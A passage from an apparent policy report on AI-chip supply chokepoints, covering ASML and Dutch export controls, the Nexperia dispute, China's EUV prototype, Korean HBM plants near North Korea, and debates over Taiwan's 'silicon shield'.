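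The strongest argument for the bill is that existing controls have not stopped SMIC from making AI processors. But those processors are expensive, because only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. A broker quoted by Hindustan Times also thinks that Chinese fabs cannot shrink their circuits further with the tools they have. If he is right, the EUV ban is holding China back, and the Dutch have kept that ban in place without the MATCH Act. The bill would slow production on machines China already has, but it could antagonize the one government that can license EUV exports. That risk may be modest, since the Dutch have given way each time so far and have their own reasons for keeping EUV from China.

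### Nexperia

The case of Nexperia, another Dutch company, shows how China can retaliate. The company, based in Nijmegen, was once part of Philips and makes very simple chips, such as diodes and single transistors, that often sell for a few cents each. It prints them on wafers mainly in Hamburg and Manchester, and sends about 70 percent of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing. Wingtech, a Chinese company partly owned by state investors, took over Nexperia in 2019.

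The United States put Wingtech on its list of restricted companies in December 2024. The trouble began on 29 September 2025, when it extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods that no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for up to a year, but did not give the state ownership of the company. He said that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and money out of Europe. Nexperia's European managers meanwhile went to a court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator.

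Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. Karremans denied acting on American instructions. Both can be true, because the American rule made Zhang's position a problem for the Dutch even if they had their own complaints about him.

On 4 October China prohibited exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The chips were easy to make, and several other companies sold similar ones, but carmakers test and approve each part before they use it, and approving a replacement takes months. Within weeks Honda stopped work at a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers warned that they would have to do the same. At the end of October Nexperia's Dutch management made the split worse by halting wafer deliveries to the Dongguan plant, saying it had not paid for them.

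Trump and Xi Jinping settled the most urgent part when they met in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China began exempting chips for civilian use from its export ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. Zhang stayed suspended because the court, not the minister, had suspended him, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company. By then the Chinese plants had begun looking for wafers elsewhere and no longer took instructions from Nijmegen.

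The Dutch government had legal power over the company's headquarters, but most of the chips were finished at a plant in China, so China could cut off the supply at once. Its ban hurt European carmakers that had no part in the dispute. The United States, whose new rule had set off the affair, gave the Dutch little help and negotiated a resolution directly with China.

China has no such hold over the EUV scanner, because ASML does not finish it in China or ship it there, but China can restrict raw materials. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their DUV rules, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, closely modelled on the foreign direct product rule, then suspended them for a year in the truce with the United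 States. Rare-earth magnets move the parts of a scanner that hold the mask and the wafer. ASML buys such components well ahead, so a short ban would do little, but a long one could delay new machines for everybody.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

Espionage is a more lasting danger to the monopoly than retaliation. In 2019 an American court awarded ASML $845 million against XTAL, an already bankrupt company founded by former ASML employees who had taken ASML's software for improving masks. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had stolen technical data. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia. None of these people is known to have taken enough information to build a scanner.

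A much larger effort came to light in December 2025, when Reuters reported that scientists in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year (excerpted in OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*). The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers, some using false names, had worked out how to copy the company's design, and the team had used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) cites a China specialist who called it a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. As with A.Q. Khan at Almelo, people carried the knowledge out, but these engineers took it to a state that could spend billions on using it.

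The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors*, which carries more of the Reuters article, says the Chinese government wanted chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was the optics. A second-hand ASML machine may contain Zeiss mirrors, but China would have to make its own mirrors to build scanners in any number.

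Most evidence since then concerns the light source. In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up showed one at an industrial fair in Shanghai and said commercial production was three to five years away. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the company's own figures of just over 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous running. Commercial scanners need hundreds of watts for months at a time. ASML's sources produced about 10 watts in the early 2010s and did not reach 250 until 2017. A follower should be quicker, since it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it.

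*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects China's announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that controls are pointless. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said China will have advanced lithography by 2030, but he did not specify EUV, and his company would gain from looser controls. A Huawei executive confirmed in October that China was developing an EUV scanner but gave no date, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

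China's progress with older machines is a better guide than these forecasts. Building an immersion DUV scanner takes many of the same skills as building an EUV one, such as lining up dozens of layers to within a few nanometres while the wafer moves at high speed. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion scanners in 2026, about two decades after ASML began selling such machines. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* forecasts no widespread use of the Chinese scanners in production before 2028 or 2029, and casts doubt on whether China is close to assembling even a prototype EUV scanner. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the Reuters account unless the machine in Shenzhen makes light but can't yet do much of what a scanner does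 with it.

On this evidence, working chips from a Chinese EUV machine are possible around 2030, and a scanner that could compete with ASML's is unlikely before the mid-2030s. The Chinese government might not wait for a competitive one. With a 15-watt source and mirrors as good as Zeiss's, a scanner would print seven or eight wafers an hour. A 5 nm chip has roughly 15 EUV layers, so one machine running day and night could do the EUV work for about 12 wafers a day, each with room for some 60 large AI processors. No commercial fab would buy such a slow machine, but a government that wanted the processors badly enough could build dozens.

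## Korea: AI memory within reach of North Korea

If China built its own AI processors, it would still need high-bandwidth memory for them. Two Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, sell about five-sixths of the world's supply. Their main plants in South Korea are all within 150 kilometres of North Korea, a weapon state that could wreck the plants even though it could not run them. Both companies also own large memory plants in China, which depend on American equipment.

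### Why processors wait for memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, reads memory at 3.35 terabytes a second. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, it takes about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights and about a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. A single user can therefore get at most 48 tokens a second, and a faster processor would barely help.

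Operators waste less of the processor by serving many users at once, because the accelerator can then read the weights once for all of them. But it also has to store a separate record of each conversation, and it soon runs short of memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Nvidia reported that this change alone made one 70-billion-weight model run up to 1.9 times as fast.

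### What makes the stacks hard to produce

A stack of HBM4, the generation of high-bandwidth memory that went into mass production in 2026, sends data over a path 2,048 bits wide, compared with 64 bits for an ordinary memory module. Memory makers have to line up thousands of vertical connections in every layer, and the chips are so thin that they bend when heated. SK hynix heats the whole stack and lets liquid resin flow into the gaps, while Samsung and Micron, the American supplier, press each chip onto a film.

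One bad layer usually ruins the stack. If each of 12 layers has a 1 percent chance of failing, 11 percent of stacks are lost, and at 3 percent, 31 percent are lost. HBM also takes more wafer area than ordinary memory of the same capacity. Micron has put the figure at about three times as much for its HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. Each stack sits on a control chip. SK hynix buys the one for its HBM4 from TSMC, so half the market depends on Taiwan even before packaging.

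Finished stacks must then pass the customer's tests. Samsung took about a year and a half to get its 12-layer HBM3E through Nvidia's tests. In 2026, SK hynix had trouble synchronising the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed full production until the third quarter, according to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026).

### Three companies, mostly one country

The HBM revenue shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The 2026 shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.

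| Company | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 64% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may have taken the lead since then. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix, though 권 notes that the bank worked these figures out from Korean export statistics.

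SK hynix could not exploit its customers' dependence for long, because they could turn to Samsung, which more than doubled its share of HBM in a year. On the concentration index that Akimitsu uses, the 2026 market shares for HBM give about 3,900, far below the 10,000 for EUV lithography, where ASML's customers have no other supplier. But a war in Korea would threaten SK hynix and Samsung at once. If they are counted as one supplier, the index rises to about 7,200, not far below the figure for advanced packaging.

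Micron is an American company, but it makes its HBM mainly in Taiwan and Japan, which weakens it as a fallback. It has brought forward the first shipments from a new Taiwanese plant to mid-2027 and expects a packaging plant in Singapore to add HBM capacity in the first half of 2027, according to *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* (김, 2026). The American government has legal power over the company, but a war over Taiwan could stop much of Micron's output.

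HBM is thus a chokepoint held by a country rather than by any one company. Korea's HBM supply would also be easier to replace than the supply of EUV machines, because Micron already knows how to make HBM and could expand outside Korea within a few years, while a second EUV supplier would have to start almost from nothing.

### The shortage of 2026

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, and the two compete for the same factories. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to 조, in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*. The average price was therefore about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier. Even at such prices, the industry could add very little output, and the next large factories will not open until 2028.

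Despite the wider rise in memory prices, HBM was cheaper in the second quarter than a year earlier because HBM3E prices were falling and HBM4 was late, Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports. While SK hynix waited for approval of its HBM4, it switched some production to ordinary DRAM, which had become very profitable. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027. Samsung has already sold almost all the HBM it can make that year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

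The shortage is good evidence that nobody could quickly replace the Korean plants. Samsung and SK hynix had 38 and 29 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter (The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026)), and the remaining suppliers had almost no spare capacity. This could change, since the memory business is prone to gluts. Shares in both companies have fallen to about half their peaks because investors fear another glut. In a glut, other plants could make up for the loss of one Korean factory, but hardly for the loss of all of them.

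### The plants and the border

The distances in the table are approximate, in a straight line from the nearest North Korean territory.

| Site | Company | Main work | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwaseong | Samsung | DRAM and processors | 70 km |
| Pyeongtaek | Samsung | DRAM, including chips for HBM | 90 km |
| Icheon | SK hynix | DRAM, including chips for HBM | 95 km |
| Cheonan and Asan | Samsung | Stacking and packaging of HBM | 115 km |
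| Cheongju | SK hynix | HBM and storage memory | 145 km |

Most of the artillery that threatens Seoul cannot reach these plants. North Korea's long-range guns and older rocket launchers have ranges of roughly 40 to 65 kilometres. But its newer 300-millimetre rockets can fly about 200 kilometres, and its short-range ballistic missiles can reach all of South Korea. In August 2024 it displayed 250 launchers for a small ballistic missile with a range of about 100 kilometres, enough to reach the first three sites in the table.

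Russia has fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine, which gave North Korea a chance to improve them. Ukrainian officials told Reuters in early 2025 that the missiles had become accurate to within 50 to 100 metres. A large fab is several hundred metres long, so missiles that accurate could hit one. South Korean and American interceptors would stop some missiles, but North Korea could fire many at once.

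As at Zaporizhzhia, an attacker could keep the plant from working by damaging its power supply outside the site. In March 2018 a power cut of about half an hour at Pyeongtaek ruined tens of thousands of wafers, and a destroyed substation would take far longer to repair.

About 28,500 American troops are stationed in Korea to back up the 1953 treaty. Their largest base, Camp Humphreys, and the American air base at Osan are both within about 10 kilometres of Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant. A heavy attack on the plant would endanger Americans, which presumably helps deter North Korea. But North Korea would want to hit the bases early in any war, and missiles that missed could land on the plant. The United States can also move its defences elsewhere, as it did in 2025 when it sent some Patriot interceptors to the Middle East for several months.

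### Why North Korea would destroy and China would rather capture

North Korea could not run a captured memory fab because it would need foreign machines, chemicals and engineers. It could gain only from threatening the plants or, in a war, from the harm their loss would do to South Korea and the United States. In 1994, the threat to Seoul made American officials hesitate to bomb Yongbyon. A threat to the fabs would be similar, except that the damage would now reach every buyer of AI accelerators. Carrying it out would probably start a war that the North Korean government could not survive. A smaller attack is easier to imagine, since in 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people, and the South fired back without starting a war.

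China would lose from such an attack, because Chinese companies buy huge amounts of Korean memory. It would gain from capturing working plants and the people who run them, but it has no territorial claim on South Korea and would have to fight South Korean and American forces to occupy Icheon.

Hiring engineers is a far cheaper way to obtain memory technology. In December 2025, Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the leak of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. They alleged that one former employee had copied hundreds of production steps by hand. CXMT had 9 percent of the DRAM market by the third quarter of 2026. Herald Business reports that Apple has lobbied the American government for permission to use CXMT's chips.

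### The Korean plants inside China

Some Korean memory plants are already in China. Samsung makes about 40 percent of its NAND, which stores data without power, at Xi'an (The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*). SK hynix makes a large part of its DRAM at Wuxi and more NAND at Dalian, in a plant it bought from Intel. None of the three plants makes HBM, but AI data centres also need ordinary memory and storage.

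When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, it gave Korean-owned plants there a temporary exemption. A year later it made them "validated end-users", which let suppliers ship most American equipment to them without a licence for each delivery. On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, announced the end of this status in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It said it would license equipment to keep the plants operating but not to expand or upgrade them. The formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 31 December. The bureau estimated that suppliers would have to file 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result.

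Jie (2025) reported fears in Korea that production would be disrupted (*South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*). The day before the rule took effect, sources told Reuters that Samsung and SK hynix had received annual licences for 2026 (*US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, The Star, 2025). The new licences limit quantities, and the companies must renegotiate them every year.

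The policy seems to be looser in practice than on paper. According to The Straits Times, Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from chips with about 200 layers of memory cells to chips with 286, and SK hynix has permission to make chips with up to 240 layers at Dalian. Both companies say they are working closely with Washington. Strict limits would also help Chinese competitors. YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker, overtook Samsung in the Chinese market in 2026, with a share of 38.5 percent in the second quarter.

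American officials can let billions of dollars' worth of Korean factories in China become obsolete by refusing licences. Chinese officials could stop those factories' exports overnight, as they did with Nexperia's. They have been careful with Korean chips so far. When China punished Korea in 2017 for hosting an American missile-defence battery, it closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, a Korean company, but kept buying Korean memory. China has less reason to hold back as its own memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, grow.

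When China barred Micron's products from important infrastructure in 2023, American officials reportedly asked the Korean government to discourage Samsung and SK hynix from taking over Micron's sales.

### Dalian and New York

SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. It wants to help pay for them by expanding production at Dalian, which requires American equipment. According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), the Commerce Department had not decided on the licences for that equipment by early November 2026, and the two sides were still negotiating Dalian's ordinary licence for 2027.

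SK hynix says it would only put machines into an existing empty room. Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that American officials see a possible expansion or upgrade. China's state-run *Global Times* used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the United States risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. SK hynix does have something to bargain with, since American officials are eager for the New York plants.

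In 2024 SK hynix announced a $3.87 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that would stack and package HBM from 2028. The memory chips would still come from Korea, so the plant could not run for long if the Korean fabs stopped.

### Keeping HBM from China

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of HBM itself. The rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area. Every type then in production exceeded that limit, and an HBM3 stack, from the generation before HBM3E, delivers nearly 7. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to stacks made in Korea. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged in 2025 that HBM supply would limit Huawei's output of AI processors more than fab capacity would. Huawei has since announced its own HBM.

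HBM can still reach China inside a finished accelerator, which comes under separate rules. From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the export of nearly 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. They included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which both contain HBM. Nobody has disclosed how many were shipped. In November 2026 the department began requiring licences for advanced processors that Samsung and TSMC make for Chinese customers, and both companies halted some shipments.

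The Korean government has mostly tried to reduce the cost to its companies. Three months before the HBM rule, its trade minister, Cheong In-kyo, said that the United States should offer Korea incentives in return for help with export controls. When the rule came out, the government said it expected only a limited effect. The Dutch, under similar pressure, wrote their own licensing rules and so kept some control over ASML's sales. Korea has avoided passing a law that might provoke China, but American officials now decide each year what equipment Samsung and SK hynix may bring into their Chinese plants.

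## Taiwan and the silicon shield argument

Taiwan makes most of the processors for AI accelerators and does most of the assembly that joins them to Korean memory. It also has the weakest security guarantee of the chip hosts, and China claims it. According to the silicon shield argument, Taiwan's chips help protect it because an attack would cut off China's own supply and lead other countries, above all the United States, to intervene to save theirs.

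### How large Taiwan's share is

In January 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Taiwan makes 97 percent of high-end chips. Tripp Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, calls this a slight overstatement and puts the share at 90 percent. Roger Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* reports estimates of 90 to 92 percent for logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data) below 10 nm.

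The 92 percent figure, which the US International Trade Commission used in 2023, comes from an industry estimate of capacity in 2019. Since then TSMC has opened a fab in Arizona, and Samsung, Intel and SMIC have added some advanced capacity. The share also depends on which chips count as advanced. Very few companies can make 3 nm chips, so Taiwan's share of those is probably higher than its share of all chips below 10 nm. Bessent may have meant the narrower group.

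Taiwan's share of all chips is much smaller, at about 21 percent of world capacity. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan’s Semiconductor Dilemma* puts it at 60 percent, and the United States Institute of Peace podcast *‘Silicon Shield’* puts it at 65. Both seem to have taken a figure for contract chipmaking, in which a company makes chips that others designed, and applied it to the whole industry. TSMC alone had 53 percent of the contract business in 2022, according to AsiaNews' *For its own 'well-being', China won’t invade Taiwan, says TSMC founder* (2022), and up to 70 percent by late 2026, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by TSMC founder Morris Chang*.

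The dependence on Taiwan is at least as great for AI accelerators as for advanced chips in general. TSMC makes the processors for nearly all accelerators used outside China, including Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's, and packages most of them. Taiwanese companies also assemble about 90 percent of AI servers, the machines that hold the accelerators, according to Digi24's *Alianța care decide viitorul AI și echilibrul tehnologic global*, a Romanian report on an article in *Foreign Affairs*. But they do much of that work in Mexico and other countries, so a war in Taiwan would disrupt server assembly less than if they did it all on the island.

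### From laptops to AI chips

The argument began with computers rather than advanced chips. Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong, described Taiwan as the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan, in the newspaper article *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000). He named TSMC alongside the computer makers Acer and Quanta, and wrote that an attack on such companies would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of customers such as IBM, Dell and Cisco. He argued that the United States would therefore very probably defend Taiwan, as it had gone to war over Kuwait in 1991, which he thought it did mainly for the oil. He expected China's president, Jiang Zemin, to understand this, because Jiang was a former electronics minister whose son was a partner in a Shanghai chip factory with a Taiwanese businessman.

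Addison (2001) made the case again in the *Taipei Times* before his book came out. Jeremy Chiang, a Taiwanese researcher interviewed by USIP, points out that the book based Taiwan's importance on its market share in electronics, not on technology that others lacked. Market share alone made a poor chokepoint, as Taiwanese companies moved much of their laptop and phone production to China within about ten years.

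Addison revised the argument for his 2009 documentary, which no longer relied mainly on an American rescue, as he later explained on SemiWiki, a chip industry site. The film argued that China would hold back because an attack would do too much harm to China itself, which he compared to the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. In the words of a Taipei Times (2009) review, the computer chip had "guaranteed Taiwan's survival". Chih-Yuan Lu, the president of the Taiwanese chipmaker Macronix, who appears in the film, was less comfortable. He compared the industry to jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself. It attracts robbers, and if two of them fight over it, one may break it to stop the other from having it.

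By the time Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, adopted the phrase, TSMC led the world in chipmaking and the phrase referred to chips. In *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy*, Tsai (2021) called the chip industry a "silicon shield" that lets Taiwan protect itself and others when authoritarian regimes try to disrupt supply chains. She gave chips only a few sentences and wrote far more about democracy, military reform and Taiwan's place in the first island chain, the line of islands from northern Japan to Borneo. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that a year later she was still telling audiences that the great powers' shared dependence on Taiwanese chips was "not a risk".

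TSMC's leaders have been less consistent. In the summer of 2022 its chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invasion would stop the fabs and cause "great economic turmoil in China", so people would think twice (Liberty Times). Taiwan's economy minister told reporters that Liu was right (Taipei Times (2022)). That October the company's founder, Morris Chang, said China would not invade if it wanted economic well-being. But in a 2023 interview with *The New York Times*, Liu said that chips would neither cause nor prevent an invasion. The Taipei Times (2023) and 9to5Mac (2023) took this as a rejection of the silicon shield.

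### What the world would lose

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged American chip companies to study what would happen if they lost Taiwan. Their trade association hired the consulting firm McKinsey. In a confidential report described by Mickle, McKinsey estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion, about twice the fall in the 2008 recession. China's output would fall by 16 percent, or $2.8 trillion. Many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips in stock to operate for several months.

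The report's loss figures are so large because they cover far more than AI processors. Taiwan makes about a third of the basic chips in cars, tractors, phone masts and pacemakers. A carmaker cannot sell a car that lacks a cheap chip, as Nexperia's customers found, so the lost output is worth many times as much as the missing chips.

The exact percentages are doubtful. The trade association stood to gain from a frightening figure, and so did the Biden officials who had encouraged the work, because they were asking Congress for $50 billion in subsidies for American fabs. The report is also more than four years old. It came before the American controls of October 2022, which have pushed China to buy and develop alternatives, and before the AI boom, which has made the American economy more dependent on TSMC, so China might no longer lose more than the United States.

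Other estimates differ mainly because they cover different events. Bloomberg Economics put the worldwide cost of a war over Taiwan at more than $10 trillion and that of a blockade at about half as much. A US government analysis put the cost of a blockade at up to $2.5 trillion. The higher figures include damage unrelated to chips, such as lost shipping and the collapse of trade between China and the West. A war would do enormous economic harm to China even if chip supplies were unaffected, and it is hard to say how much more the loss of chips would deter it.

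### Supplies that an invader cannot capture

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the usual account of the shield gets the mechanism wrong. If TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese supplies alone, its fabs would be a reason to invade, because China could catch up in a single step by capturing and running them. Japan had a similar motive in the Second World War when it seized the oilfields of what is now Indonesia, since an army that holds an oilfield can pump the oil.

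A TSMC fab needs ASML's scanners, design software mostly from American companies, and chemicals from Japan. An army that captured every fab in Taiwan would still have none of these suppliers. Pham and Scholten call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They argue that the whole network, of which TSMC is only one part, deters China. Mark Liu made the same point in 2022, saying that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because the company depends on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

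Their study *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) sets out the wider theory and enters an old dispute over whether trade prevents war. IGCC, a University of California research institute, notes that most earlier work relied on total exports and imports of finished goods. Those totals count a dollar of shirts the same as a dollar of lithography mirrors. Pham and Scholten separate out trade in complex value chains, in which companies in several countries each supply something the final product needs. They expect this trade to deter war far better than other trade, because a conqueror cannot take over suppliers in third countries.

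Pham and Scholten tested the idea by examining which international crises escalated. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. A researcher might record, for example, whether the two sides in each crisis traded heavily, shared a border or had powerful allies. The method suits this question because a condition may matter only in combination with others, which a comparison of averages could miss. They conclude that complex value chains do, on the whole, keep the peace.

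The result gives their theory some support, but it does not establish how safe Taiwan is. Qualitative comparative analysis finds patterns but does not measure how much each condition contributes. Causation may also run the other way, since companies prefer to build supply chains between countries they expect to stay at peace. A study of crises includes only disputes that are already serious, so it provides little evidence of how often value chains prevent disputes from starting. Pham and Scholten's case study of chips illustrates the mechanism but cannot show whether it works, because the width of the Taiwan Strait, Taiwan's army and the possibility of American help could each explain why China has not invaded.

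Their point about suppliers also explains what China would fail to gain better than what it would lose. China already has to do without EUV scanners, so nobody can threaten to stop selling them. It could still lose its supply of older scanners and their servicing, American design software, and the chips that TSMC makes for Chinese customers. But the Dutch, German, Japanese and American governments would all have to keep withholding these things, perhaps for years after the fighting ended. Pham and Scholten worry about that too, because they think American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe and that China has noticed.

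They expect the network to be better at deterring an invasion than at deterring a blockade or other pressure short of war. They suggest it could deter those too, but only if governments made clear beforehand which Chinese actions would trigger a cut-off and what China could do to end it.

### Does Beijing count the chips?

China's Communist government claimed Taiwan for decades before the island made its first chip, so critics conclude that chips cannot have much to do with whether China attacks. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that this confuses China's reasons for wanting Taiwan with its reasons for not having invaded. He argues that China has wanted the island for 75 years but held back because an invasion would have done it more harm than good, and that chips have become part of that calculation over the past 25 years. McKinney also co-wrote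 the broken nest proposal, under which Taiwan would threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invades.

His logic is sound, but it shows only that chips could affect the decision. They would make a difference if the other considerations were closely balanced, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether they are. McKinney expects the threat to disable the fabs to improve deterrence marginally at most.

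He does have evidence that people in China think about TSMC in these terms. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, a well-known Chinese economist, called for China to seize the company to secure its industries. The columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible "springboard" for the Chinese economy. Both are commentators, not policymakers. Both also treat the chips as a reason to take Taiwan, which is awkward for the silicon shield argument. Their remarks fit better with what the Truman Project, an American foreign policy group, calls a "silicon prize". If China captured the fabs intact, it would gain power over every economy that needs their chips, much as oil and gas exports have helped Russia withstand sanctions.

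American chip executives used to find the economic argument convincing. When officials warned them about a blockade or invasion of Taiwan at a classified briefing in the autumn of 2021, they asked why Xi Jinping would do something so damaging to China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, Sullivan told them on a White House call that governments would evidently seize territory even when it hurt them economically.

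Pham and Scholten answer that Russia sold mostly oil, gas and other raw materials and could find new buyers for much of what Europe stopped taking, whereas China could not replace TSMC. The distinction is fair, but it assumes that leaders correctly judge how long a war will last. The Russian government seems to have expected to win within days or weeks. A Chinese leader who made the same mistake would expect only a short interruption in the supply of chips, which Chinese companies could cover from stock.

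### Would chips bring the Americans in?

The Gulf War is a less reassuring comparison than Addison intended. Kuwait's oil did not stop Iraq from invading in 1990 and was probably one reason it invaded. The oil helped bring a rescue only after the invasion. Retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 oil wells on fire, but crews put out the last of them in November 1991, and Kuwait was producing about as much oil as before within roughly two years. If TSMC's fabs were destroyed, replacing them would take much longer. Iraq, unlike China, also had no nuclear weapons, so the American-led coalition could fight it without risking nuclear war.

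Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, argues in the Taipei Times that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid even without its chip industry, because of the island's location. He writes that the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, while Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most. The United States supported Taiwan even when it was a dictatorship, so he doesn't think democracy is the reason either.

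American policy was less steady than Oeuillet suggests. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would not use its forces to defend Taiwan. He reversed course that June, after North Korea invaded the South, and sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954 and helped it through two crises with China that decade. Chips played no part in these decisions. They are also not the most likely reason the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups in 1996, after China fired missiles into the strait. The United States had sent ships there long before Taiwan's exports mattered, though Addison took the 1996 deployment as a sign that Washington would protect those exports.

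Chips may still have added to the older American motive for defending Taiwan. According to Mickle, American officials used to see the commitment as good for Taiwan but risky for the United States. Now losing the island would badly hurt the American economy. It would also hurt the armed forces, since TSMC makes chips for F-35 fighters and secure communications networks, as Roger Liu notes. Liu thinks the shield shifts with the rivalry between the United States and China, and he warns against treating it as insurance.

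A government with more to lose is not necessarily more willing to fight. An American president could decide that a war would destroy the fabs and that a quick settlement would preserve the supply of chips. McKinney saw this thinking in Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, who in 2023 objected strongly to the idea of destroying TSMC during an invasion because it would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that she seemed ready to keep buying chips from an occupied Taiwan.

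Some Americans object to the silicon shield because they fear it would commit the United States to defending Taiwan. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warned in November that dependence on Taiwanese chips could drag the country into a war with a nuclear-armed China over interests that matter little to most Americans. He does not think protecting TSMC's fabs in Taiwan justifies intervention. Even TSMC's huge investment in Arizona worries him, because it may come to look like "a large bribe" for American protection. Pham and Scholten instead fear that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make enough of its own chips.

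Goldstein's article is an example of the resentment that Oeuillet expected. Oeuillet argues that when Taiwan presents its chips as a reason to defend it, foreigners hear a blackmailer threatening their electronics. The Heritage Foundation also warned that the industry could become a "terrible political liability". Oeuillet wants Taiwan to appeal to voters in other democracies on behalf of its 23 million people and leave its economic leverage to officials. He adds that Taiwan's technological leadership may not last, and if another country or technology displaced TSMC, Taiwan would have lost what it had taught its friends to value.

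### Export controls and what China still buys

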